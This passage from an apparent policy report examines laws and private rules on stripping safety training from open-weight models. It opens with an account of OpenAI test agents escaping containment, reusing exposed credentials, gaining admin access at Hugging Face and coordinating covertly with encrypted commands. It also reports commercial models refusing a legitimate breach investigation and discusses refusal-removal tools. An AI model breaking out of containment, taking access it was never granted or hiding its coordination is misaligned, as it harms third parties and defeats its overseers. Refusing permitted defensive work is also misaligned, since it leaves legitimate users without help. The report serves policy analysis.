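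The next day agents began reaching the internet again, through a different flaw in Artifactory. Some of them inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online, and on 11 July they uploaded datasets that exploited weaknesses in the company's servers. Within 13 hours of first running their own commands there, they had administrator access to several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two employees of the AI evaluation organisation and an outside contractor, describes how the agents coordinated the attack on an unauthorised message board.

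Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with its AI-assisted monitoring and shut the agents out on 13 July. According to the company's summary, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently connected with hacking tests. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI linked the attack to its own models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release had done most of the hacking, and a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards had done some of it.

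Almost any exception for evaluators would have covered OpenAI's test, since its purpose was to make models safer. Such an exception needs conditions on containment as well as purpose. It could require evaluators to keep monitoring a model after removing its refusals. OpenAI concluded that the system-level safeguards on its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe, but it had turned them off for the test.

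An exception can easily be too wide. Two members of the US House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the breach as an example of the danger. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require developers to report serious incidents only if they happened outside structured testing, but the breach began inside a test.

### The models that refused to help

Hugging Face wanted AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and work out what an intruder had done. It first sent the material to commercial models over the internet, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and that the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

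The company didn't name the models at first. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reported that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had refused "a large part of that work". TechRadar's *In a twist of irony, a Chinese open source GLM 5.2* adds that Fable 5 reportedly passes cybersecurity questions to an older, less capable model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has similar restrictions, but Forlini names only Anthropic's models as having refused.

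The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and used it to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the usual days, and to decipher most of the commands that the agents had encrypted. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log inside the company, whereas using a commercial service would have sent them outside.

Hugging Face identified the model as Z.ai's official release, so no tool had stripped its safety training. Its compliance is consistent with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 never refused to build exploits when the request contained no malicious purpose.

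The breach is good evidence that defenders need capable open-weight models, but much weaker evidence that they need Heretic. A ban on stripping tools wouldn't have delayed Hugging Face. It could have if Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 to refuse as firmly as Claude, because the team would have had to strip the model, or find a stripped copy, during an emergency. Better safety training in open models would therefore increase both the benefit and the harm of a ban.

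Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that defenders can't have their tools refusing to examine malicious code or their accounts getting flagged during an attack. His business depends on open models, so he has a reason to say this, but the log analysis supports his claim. In its disclosure, Hugging Face was more cautious and said the experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

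Other people disagreed about the remedy. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told reporters that restricting legitimate defenders puts them at a disadvantage when attackers can get capable models. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Baird, wanted companies to keep their safeguards and get better at deciding whom to exempt. According to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026), Anthropic was already adjusting how often its safeguards blocked legitimate work by mistake.

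### Vetted access and the people it leaves out

The companies had begun to do what Kothari suggested. With vetted access, a company checks who a customer is and then provides a model that refuses less. OpenAI started such a programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals. In April it announced that it would expand the programme to thousands of people and hundreds of security teams. It also released GPT-5.4-Cyber. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* explains that this model refuses legitimate security work less often and can analyse software without its source code. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

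In August OpenAI split its programme for defenders, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported how often each version responded to requests for advanced security work, such as combining several exploits or bypassing a login.

| Version | Who can use it | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Ordinary customers | 1.5% |
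| GPT-5.6 Sol without system-level cyber safeguards | Daybreak Blue members | 2% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red members | 95% |

The model refused nearly all of these requests from Blue members, even though they had passed OpenAI's checks. Removing the external safeguards made almost no difference, presumably because the model itself was still trained to refuse. The test covered only advanced work, so Blue may be more useful for routine defence, but a defender who needs a working exploit has to qualify for Red.

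The best model is even harder to get. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI would at first offer GPT-6 Cyber to only a few approved customers. According to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber*, an organisation needs Red access and separate approval for this model. Red members must also manage their staff's logins through a central identity system, which a bank will already have but a volunteer who maintains a free program probably won't.

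Anthropic was more selective with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected defenders. SecureWorld's *Alert* notes that outside researchers have had only intermittent access to Mythos, which made it harder to check Z.ai's claims that GLM-5.2 matched it. Customers can also lose access after they have come to depend on it, as users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did in June.

Access programmes can miss important defenders. OpenAI added Hugging Face, one of the most important companies in AI, to Trusted Access only after the breach, when the programme was more than five months old. OpenAI didn't say in its statement whether Hugging Face had applied earlier. Membership in OpenAI's programme wouldn't have changed how Claude responded, so a security team may need approval from several companies before an emergency begins.

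Some smaller organisations will benefit indirectly, because OpenAI lets firms such as IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike build its security models into products and services for their customers. This won't help a researcher who wants to examine refusals, because that work requires the weights. Computer security programmes also aren't designed for content moderators or counterterrorism trainers.

One clear advantage of vetted access over a stripped model is that the company keeps control. Vetted access could replace stripped models for much security work if companies approved people quickly and let them do advanced tasks. Until then, a ban on stripping tools would make defenders more dependent on a few companies' decisions about whom to trust.

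### What counts as a chilling effect

Critics of a ban also worry about a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful research or speech for fear of legal trouble. For example, a statute might exempt evaluators, but one of them might stop removing safety training anyway because the exemption is hard to understand. If the statute had no exemption, the evaluator's work would be illegal, and the lost research would be a direct result of the ban rather than a chilling effect.

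Suppose researchers would complete 100 projects a year without a ban. If the ban forbids 20 of them and researchers complete only 65 of the 80 it allows, the ban prevents 20 projects directly and another 15 through its chilling effect. A fuller count would also include papers that researchers delayed, stripped of useful detail or moved to another country.

A safeguard blocked Hugging Face's work with Claude. Nobody was afraid of a lawsuit, so this doesn't count as a chilling effect. The Copyright Office similarly distinguished account bans from the law when it refused an exemption for AI research.

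### How to measure it

The easiest method is to ask people. In a survey that NTIA published in 2016, 60 percent of security researchers cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw. This shows that the fear was common, but not how often it led researchers to abandon a project. Researchers who have had legal trouble may also be more likely to answer such a survey.

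In *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (2017), Alexander Gamero-Garrido and colleagues asked a range of companies for explicit permission to test the security of their products, and looked at whether the answer depended on who was asking. They also surveyed researchers about their experience of legal threats, their more general worries and how these affected their choice of work. Researchers' fears are more reasonable if companies really do withhold permission. But a company that refuses permission won't necessarily threaten to sue, and the survey relies on researchers' own accounts of why they dropped a project.

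Counting legal threats gives firmer evidence of individual cases, but it misses researchers who received a letter and quietly gave in, and those who never started. A low count could mean that companies are tolerant or that researchers are already too frightened to provoke them. Abandoned papers are even harder to count, because the known ones, such as the paper Felten's team withdrew, are mostly those whose authors protested. Universities could gather better evidence by checking how many of the projects their ethics boards approved never led to a publication, and asking why.

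A change in the law offers the best chance of measuring the law's effect on research without relying on what people say. When the Librarian of Congress exempted good-faith security research from part of section 1201, researchers became freer to test some products but not others. Suppose papers on the newly exempt products rose from 40 to 60 a year, while papers in a comparable field that the law had never restricted rose from 50 to 60. The comparison field grew by 20 percent, so the first group would probably have reached 48 without the exemption. The other 12 papers would be an estimate of the research the old rule had prevented, including both work it had forbidden and lawful work it had discouraged.

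Jonathon Penney used a related method in *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016) and found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after June 2013, when newspapers revealed how much the NSA was monitoring online. Reading these articles was legal throughout, so the drop is unusually clear evidence that fear can change lawful behaviour. It doesn't show how far a ban on tools that remove safety training would affect researchers, who have more to lose from a prosecution than Wikipedia readers but also better access to lawyers.

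The case that such a ban would chill AI research rests mainly on what has happened in computer security. Fear hasn't stopped researchers from publishing work on changing or protecting refusals, with *Refusal Steering* and *Decoy Direction Optimization* as recent examples, but there is no way to tell from published papers how many others were abandoned. A legislature considering a ban could pay for a survey of researchers first and repeat it afterward. It could also compare research on refusals with research on another feature of open-weight models that the ban didn't cover.

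### A safe harbour for AI research

Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Companies' terms of service generally forbade this, and researchers who did it could lose their accounts with little explanation. Midjourney, for instance, had repeatedly banned Reid Southen, a film artist who was showing that its image generator could reproduce scenes from films.

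Under the proposal, companies would promise not to sue people who do safety research in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find, and not to close their accounts. To stop criminals from posing as researchers, a company could let universities or other independent bodies decide who qualifies, or review suspensions through a fair appeal process.

AI companies have since adopted parts of this, but their programmes fall short of the general protection that Longpre's team wanted. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to invited researchers who could find a general way round its safeguards. OpenAI offered $25,000 in 2025 for a similar result on biology questions, but participants had to sign a confidentiality agreement. These programmes authorise particular attacks on particular products, and a researcher who can't publish the result gains little academic freedom. Vetted access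 gives members a more useful model, but the company still chooses the members.

Company promises not to ban or sue researchers would matter less for research on stripped models, because a researcher who has downloaded the weights has no account to lose and the licence often allows modification. If Congress banned stripping tools, Meta could promise not to sue but couldn't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, so any protection for researchers would have to be in the statute.

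It would also be better to base the protection on what people do than on where they work. A hobbyist who removes the safety training from a small model on a disconnected computer, and publishes the measurements but not the weights, creates little danger. OpenAI's evaluators had excellent credentials, but they kept testing after an alarm on 27 June. A sensible safe harbour would cover the hobbyist and require a laboratory in OpenAI's position to stop and investigate before continuing.

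## Laws that already reach stripped models

No country appears to have passed a law aimed at software that strips safety training from language models, but existing laws apply to some stripped models and some of the people who make, supply or use them. The European Union puts most of the responsibility on the original developer, Britain has created an offence for one especially harmful kind of model, and the United States relies mainly on ordinary criminal law.

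### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, normally the developer that first supplies it in the EU under its own name. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), somebody who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced models.

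As a rough guide, the Commission looks at whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much the original training used, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

Stripping a model takes far less computation than either fixed threshold. The Financial Times removed Llama 3.3's refusals in less than ten minutes. A machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is faster than most home computers, would perform at most 6 × 10¹⁷ operations in that time. The lower threshold is more than 50,000 times that number.

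Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) identify retraining as a loophole in laws that depend on computing power. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, similarly object that a change using little computing power can greatly alter a model's risks. They cite Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg, who would count changing a model's parameters to get around its safeguards as a substantial modification.

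A regulator could defend that view, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the basic test includes systemic risk. But the Commission moves duties to the modifier partly because the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen how the risk would change, whereas any developer that publishes weights today can foresee stripping. Most stripping therefore probably falls outside the rule, though the guidelines aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

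Becoming a provider would often make little difference. Someone who stripped a model that has no systemic risk and released it under a free licence would need a copyright policy and a summary of any data used in the modification, but would not have to restore the refusals. The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk, because the new provider must notify the Commission and then assess and reduce the risk. It is hard to see how anyone could meet those duties while publishing a version with no refusals.

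The Act also leaves out many people who strip models. It covers only providers who supply a model in the course of a commercial activity, even if they charge nothing. A marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) shows further exclusions for research before a model reaches the market and for individuals who use AI systems for purely personal purposes. These rules therefore don't apply to a hobbyist who strips a model and keeps it at home. Abliteration AI acts commercially, but its changes to GLM-5.3 presumably used far less than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

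### What the largest developers must do about stripping

The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must assess and reduce that risk, even if it publishes the weights under a free licence. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) notes that the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Endal and colleagues put the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of global annual revenue.

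Developers can use a voluntary code to show that they comply. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" as a source of systemic risk. Companies that sign it promise safeguards that can withstand attacks, including retraining, given how they plan to release the model. They also promise to leave a safety margin in case somebody circumvents or deactivates those safeguards. If the risk is still unacceptable, they must not release the model as planned. One option is to keep the weights private at first.

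This is a demanding standard for open-weight models, since Casper and colleagues found that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards. A developer that accepts their finding has to show that its model would be acceptably safe even with the safeguards removed. Google and Meta made much the same argument to the Financial Times. The code would require them to make it in a report to the EU's AI Office, and to compare the model's risks when its safeguards are in place with its risks when testers have drawn out everything it can do.

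The code also gives some researchers the kind of protection Longpre's team wanted. Signatories must offer a number of independent evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and must not retaliate against those who follow certain rules. A company can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days. But it still chooses the evaluators, using criteria it has published.

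According to Endal and colleagues, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral have committed to the code. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. A company that does not sign must still meet the Act's requirements, but it has to prove that it does in another way.

### The EU ban on systems that make abuse imagery

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added two prohibitions to the EU's AI Act. Both began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). One covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, and the other covers systems that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent.

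A company may not supply a system whose purpose is to make such material. It also may not supply one that lacks reasonable safeguards and foreseeably makes it "without requiring significant technical modification". The regulation's preamble lists refusal training as a possible safeguard.

It is unclear whether stripping counts as a significant technical modification. It changes the model's weights, which sounds significant, but a beginner can do it in minutes with free software. If it counts, the developer of an open-weight image generator need not guard against it; otherwise, the developer may have to take account of what people can do with a stripping tool. The preamble makes the second reading less severe by requiring only reasonable corrective measures and allowing for open-source releases.

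A company that strips an image generator and then supplies it would have a weaker defence, since its customers wouldn't need to modify anything. The new rules probably wouldn't apply to most stripped language models, because the prohibition on child abuse material uses an older EU definition that covers visual depictions and live performances, not written stories. Heretic itself doesn't generate child abuse material.

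A business breaks the EU's rule on use only if it uses a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material, whether or not it had to get round safeguards first. Using a badly protected system for something else remains legal. The preamble also accepts that testers may need to check whether a system can produce child abuse material, where national law gives them a defence.

### The British offence

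In Britain, section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to build, modify, possess or supply a "thing" that is "for use for creating" child sexual abuse images or for helping someone create them. A "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, so the offence can cover a model's weights. The maximum sentence is five years.

Prosecutors don't have to prove that the defendant intended anyone to make a particular image. A person accused of possessing or supplying the tool has a defence if they prove that they didn't know what it was and had no cause to suspect, but this defence doesn't cover making or adapting it. The words "for use for" probably still require some evidence of purpose, because otherwise the offence could cover almost any capable image generator.

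In its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the government promised that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The offence is meant for offenders who optimise models for abuse, for instance by training them on abuse images or on pictures of a specific child. The purpose of some of these models would be easy to establish in court. The factsheet describes a web page, found by the Internet Watch Foundation, with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

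However, the statute does not contain the promise to developers. It also doesn't require abuse imagery to be a tool's main use, whereas the Convention on Cybercrime applies to programs designed "primarily" for hacking. A prosecutor could therefore try to extend the offence to a tool with several uses. Heretic still looks safe from prosecution, since it works on language models and nothing suggests that Weidmann made it to produce abuse images. Someone who stripped an image generator and offered it to a forum of abusers would be at much greater risk.

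Hosts are not liable for storing such a model if they didn't know what it was and removed it promptly once they did. The police, the intelligence agencies and the communications regulator Ofcom have their own defences, and ministers can authorise other organisations to hold these models for testing. An independent researcher would need that authorisation. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* notes that the Act contains a further offence for tools that generate intimate images of adults.

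The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but prosecutors may not be able to use section 72 yet. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) gave 29 June as the date the Act would take effect. At the end of July, the official text still listed section 72 as not in force, with no start date. The firm was probably describing the Act as a whole, parts of which start at different times.

### Rules against removing labels in China and California

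China has the closest AI equivalent to section 1201. Its labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require AI services to mark generated content. Article 10 forbids anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide those labels and, like section 1201, also forbids providing tools or services that help others do so. The word "maliciously" should protect someone who removes a label by accident, or a researcher who tests how well labels survive editing.

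These measures protect labels on a model's output, not its refusals. China's main generative AI rules, issued in 2023, are more relevant to stripped models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that these rules apply to open and closed models alike and focus on matters such as content control. The rules cover services offered to the public, so a company that sold the Chinese public access to a stripped model would almost certainly break them, while someone who ran the same model privately probably wouldn't.

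California's AI Transparency Act requires companies with popular generative AI systems to put hidden marks in the images, video and audio those systems produce. If a company learns that a licensee has removed a system's ability to add these marks, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. A 2025 amendment set the act's starting date at 2 August 2026. From January 2027, the amendment also forbids hosts from knowingly offering downloads of systems that don't add the marks.

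A law on stripped models could follow the pattern of that last rule, with refusals in place of marks. But a host can check fairly easily whether a system adds a mark, while deciding whether a model refuses enough would be much harder.

### How California would have treated modified models

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of very large AI models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing or materially enabling mass casualties or similarly serious harm. The duty would also have covered "derivatives", including copies that other people had modified.

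Under the bill, a person who retrained a covered model would have become responsible for the result only if the retraining cost more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Anyone using a free stripping tool would have stayed far below both figures, so the original developer would have remained responsible for the stripped version. The bill would also have required developers to consider later modifications when they tested a model. Weidmann would have had no duties, but Meta might have had to consider what people could do with his tool before publishing a large enough Llama model.

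SB 1047 and the EU guidelines therefore both leave the developer responsible for modifications that take little compute. This is sensible because the developer is the last person who can decide not to publish the model, but it also means that neither would have discouraged anyone from writing or running Heretic.

### American criminal law and the bills before Congress

Under federal law, anyone who helps another person commit a crime can receive the same punishment as the offender. The Supreme Court held in *Rosemond v. United States* (2014) that the helper must act to further the crime and intend to bring it about. Someone who stripped a model for a friend, knowing the friend planned to use it for fraud, could well be guilty. Publishing a tool for thousands of strangers is much less likely to meet the Court's test.

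The Court's decision in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) makes a case against a toolmaker even harder to win. Mexico had sued American gun makers for supplying dealers while knowing that some of them sold to traffickers. The justices unanimously rejected the claim because Mexico had not plausibly shown that the companies took an active part in the illegal sales. Weidmann surely knows that some people will misuse Heretic, but by this reasoning that knowledge wouldn't be enough to make him liable.

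A federal law on explosives and weapons of mass destruction has a similar limit. Teaching someone to make such a weapon, or distributing information about making one, is a crime only if the person doing it intends the information to be used in a violent federal crime or knows that a particular recipient intends to use it that way. The law might apply to somebody who supplied a stripped model to a person they knew was planning a bombing. It doesn't apply to general publication without that intent or knowledge.

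British law is stricter. Under the Serious Crime Act 2007, a person can commit an offence by doing something that could assist a crime, if they believe that someone will commit the crime and that their act will help. A defendant can argue that they acted reasonably. Prosecutors might be able to charge a toolmaker under the Act, but they would have to prove what he actually believed, and he could point to the tool's lawful uses.

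Congress has not agreed on a federal framework for AI, and the government's voluntary checks on new models don't cover open-source ones. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the main powers in the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July after the Hugging Face breach. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies and fine it up to $20 million a day for refusing. Companies that had no way to shut a model down would face a separate fine of up to $2 million a day.

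The bill is about companies that build the most powerful models, and Roll Call's account of it doesn't mention stripping tools. A shutdown order would have little effect on open-weight models, since copies on other people's computers would keep working. If the rules required a shutdown switch that also worked on those copies, a developer could probably comply only by keeping the weights private.

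Senators were drafting a broader bill in September but had not published a text by the middle of the month. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their most advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in court.

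As reported, this draft is also about developers, not toolmakers. It could still affect stripping if officials judged a model unsafe to publish because people could remove its refusals. But Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with such models, and all three keep the weights of their most advanced ones private. The draft would also override state AI laws, possibly including California's labeling rules.

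### Banning an output or banning a technique

The existing laws treat similar acts very differently, depending mainly on what the model produces. The table assumes that no special defence applies.

| Act | EU | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a general stripping tool for language models | No specific ban | No specific ban, but a risk if the publisher believes it will help a crime | No specific ban |
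| Uploading a stripped language model | Probably no new duties | Same as for the tool | No specific ban |
| Supplying an image generator adapted for child abuse imagery | Banned if the supply is commercial | An offence once section 72 is in force | A crime if the supplier intends to help an offender |
| Using a stripped model to commit fraud | A crime | A crime | A crime |

The British offence and the new EU prohibitions are narrow because they are defined by material that is already illegal or made without somebody's consent. Almost nobody has a legitimate reason to own a model optimised for child abuse images, and the few who do, such as police officers and authorised testers, are easy to list. These laws restrict novelists, security companies and researchers who study refusals very little. The evidence of harm is also much stronger for this imagery than for stripped language models.

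To be effective, a ban on removing refusals would have to cover many more people, including Perplexity and OpenAI's own testers unless the legislature exempted them. But it would also cover general tools such as Heretic, which the narrow laws miss. A person who wants a model's help with a poison needs only a version with its refusals removed, not one optimised for poisons.

Legislators could try to extend the narrow approach by banning models adapted to help design biological or chemical weapons. This would catch someone who trained a model on material about nerve agents and advertised it to extremists. But most of the text such a model produces would be legal in itself, and much of it would also appear in chemistry textbooks and safety manuals. Prosecutors would have to rely on the maker's purpose, which is harder to prove than when a model is built around a named child. A general stripping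 tool would usually remain legal, because its maker needn't have any weapon in mind.

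## Rules of hosts, licences and publication norms

No law bans Heretic, but a website can refuse to store stripped models, a developer can forbid people to make them, and researchers can hold back work that would help others make them. These private rules can take effect much sooner than a statute. They also avoid the free-speech problem, because the First Amendment restricts governments and not a company's choice of what to host. Hugging Face, where researchers have counted thousands of stripped models, could do more than any other company to restrict them.

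### What Hugging Face forbids

Hugging Face's content policy dates from April 2025. *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, from ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, reproduces its most relevant parts. Users may not upload content designed to damage or break into computer systems, or content that attempts to "transmit or generate malicious code". Hugging Face can remove the content and close the account.

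Neither rule mentions safety training. The first depends on what something is designed for, so it covers a model trained to attack networks but doesn't clearly cover one that has simply lost its refusals. The second looks broader, since a model stripped of its safety training will write malware on request, but so will some ordinary models. GLM-5.2 never refused the US government's exploit-writing tasks, and nobody seems to read the policy as banning it.

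A third clause would be harder for uploaders to get around. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, users must take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that their uploads could generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Removing a model's refusals seems hard to reconcile with that duty. However, one heading suggests that the duty applies to Australian users, and Hugging Face doesn't appear to enforce it against stripped models. The company also reserves the right to moderate content outside its listed categories, which ConductAtlas describes as a case-by-case power over emerging risks. Hugging Face could therefore start removing stripped models without changing its policy.

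Lin and colleagues write that, in practice, Hugging Face doesn't restrict uncensored models in advance and steps in only when users report them. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, notes in *Hugging Face* that the platform does scan for viruses automatically, with help from the company Protect AI. A scanner can recognise a virus in a file, but the weights of a model stripped of its safety training look much like any others, so somebody normally has to run the model to find out whether it refuses harmful requests.

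Makers usually advertise the missing refusals in the model's name, so for now Hugging Face could find these models by searching for the same words that 10a Labs used. If it deleted the models it found, makers would presumably stop using those words. That would hide the models from Hugging Face, but also from many of the people looking for them.

### A removal in October 2026

In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that had been stripped of its safety training and whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. A month later, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the same developer was still offering an "unrestricted" Kimi K3.1 and another stripped GLM-5.3, which the developer claimed refused just 7.5 percent of harmful requests. Other people were openly offering models for attacking computers, and the makers of one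 claimed that it had written working ransomware in their tests. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

A rule about marketing would explain the removal, but not why other models that advertised the same purpose stayed up. Perhaps people reported only the model that was removed.

The removal can't have done much to keep people from getting hacking help, since they could still download the original GLM-5.3 and get past its safeguards with simple tricks. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, makes a better case for action by hosts. He accepts that determined criminals could strip a model themselves, but sees offering stripped models to everyone as different. He also accepts that stripped models help security professionals investigate flaws, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report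 on the same story. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, told reporters that the benefits don't outweigh the risks.

On 3 September, Huang (2026) announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Tech.eu expected the sale to close in the first half of 2027 (*Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face*, 2026), so Nvidia isn't yet responsible for Hugging Face's decisions.

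Huang promised that Hugging Face would remain open to models "from every model builder". Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open models, so it has a commercial reason to keep the site permissive. But it is also much larger than the company it is buying and has more to lose from a scandal. In July, more than 6,500 of the site's three million models, roughly 0.2 percent, had labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". Deleting all these stripped models would barely reduce traffic, though it would anger some of the developers whose goodwill Nvidia wants.

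### What the licences forbid

A developer that publishes weights attaches a licence, and some licences forbid people to remove safeguards.

| Licence | Example | Rule on removing safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama licence and use policy | Llama 3.3 | Forbids intentionally removing safety measures or helping others to do it |
| Google's Gemma terms | Gemma 3 | Forbid attempts to circumvent "safety filters" |
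| Nvidia Open Model License | Several Nemotron models | Ends the user's rights unless the user adds a similar safeguard |
| MIT | DeepSeek R1 | None |
| Apache 2.0 | GPT-OSS, Gemma 4 | None |

Meta's rule is the clearest. On its face, it forbids even the Financial Times's test of Llama 3.3. Google's is less certain, because a lawyer could argue that a filter is a separate program that checks requests, not a refusal trained into the model. Nvidia's would let a company replace the original refusals with safeguards that suit its own product, which sensibly accommodates businesses that need a model to discuss subjects such as malware.

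MIT and Apache are standard software licences that predate concerns about chatbots and allow almost any modification. MIT requires people to keep the copyright notice, and Apache also requires them to mark the files they have changed. Someone who removes the safety training from GPT-OSS and labels the result honestly therefore complies with its licence. The same applies to Weidmann's work on Gemma 4, which Google released under Apache instead of its own terms.

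Restrictive licences also cover a smaller part of the supply than they used to. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* reports that Chinese models accounted for 1 percent of new stripped models and related uploads in early 2024 and 55 percent in the second quarter of 2025. Since then the share has stayed between 43 and 51 percent. Most of these models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, much of which Alibaba has released under the permissive Apache licence. 10a Labs thinks makers of stripped models chose Qwen because it was widely used, not because it was Chinese. There is no sign that they were trying to avoid legal action by Meta, though they could easily do so if Meta began to enforce its terms.

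### Why developers rarely enforce them

No developer appears to have sued anyone for removing a model's refusals. The number of stripped Meta and Google models suggests that the people who make them don't expect to be sued. Among the stripped models that 10a Labs could trace to a Western company's original, 52 percent were based on Meta's Llama and 17 percent on Google's Gemma. Some of these were based on older versions with weaker licence terms, but many weren't.

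The closest example of enforcement concerns a leak. In 2023, Meta was giving the first Llama only to approved researchers when somebody posted the weights online. Meta sent GitHub a copyright complaint about a program that helped people download them, and GitHub took the program down. Meta was trying to control who had the model, and it has given later versions to anyone who accepts the licence.

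A developer could send Hugging Face the same kind of complaint about a stripped model. The uploader could then dispute it, and under Hugging Face's policy the developer would have 14 business days to take legal action. Suing would be risky because a court would have to consider whether copyright protects weights at all, which is still unsettled. If Meta sued and lost on that question, it might be left with a licence that is only a contract. A contract generally binds just the people who agreed to it, and someone who downloaded a stripped Llama from a stranger may never have seen Meta's terms.

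Those terms also get lost as people copy models. PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean developers' forum, describes a members-only archive whose catalogue lists four compressed models under the Apache licence, although their makers had written that the original model's licence applied. Lin and colleagues found 98 uncensored open models behind the commercial web services they studied, and at least a quarter of those models were being used in ways that broke their licences.

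Licences would be more useful against a company such as Abliteration AI than against hobbyists, since a company is easier to find and has income to lose. But the startup built its service on GLM-5.3, and Z.ai has published earlier GLM models under the MIT licence, which allows modification and commercial use. A developer that wants to prevent the removal of safety training through its licence has to prohibit it there before release and then be willing to enforce the ban.

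### What researchers choose to publish

Andy Arditi helped discover the technique that Heretic automates. In a 2024 paper, he and his colleagues showed that a small part of a model's internal workings largely determines whether it refuses a request. They acknowledged that this finding made refusals slightly easier to remove, but argued that it didn't substantially change the risk of publishing weights, because people could already remove refusals by retraining the model.

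That argument was reasonable in 2024, but it didn't anticipate a tool like Heretic. Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn". According to 何, Arditi would like researchers to look for a middle way between models that developers control completely and models with almost no limits, so that people could adapt a model without removing all of its safeguards.

A norm against publishing the finding would also have hindered people who design defences, and another team might have found it within months. Under a narrower norm, researchers could publish what they learn about refusals but would withhold easy-to-use tools and the stripped weights. This would preserve most of the scientific value, although other researchers would have more trouble checking the results.

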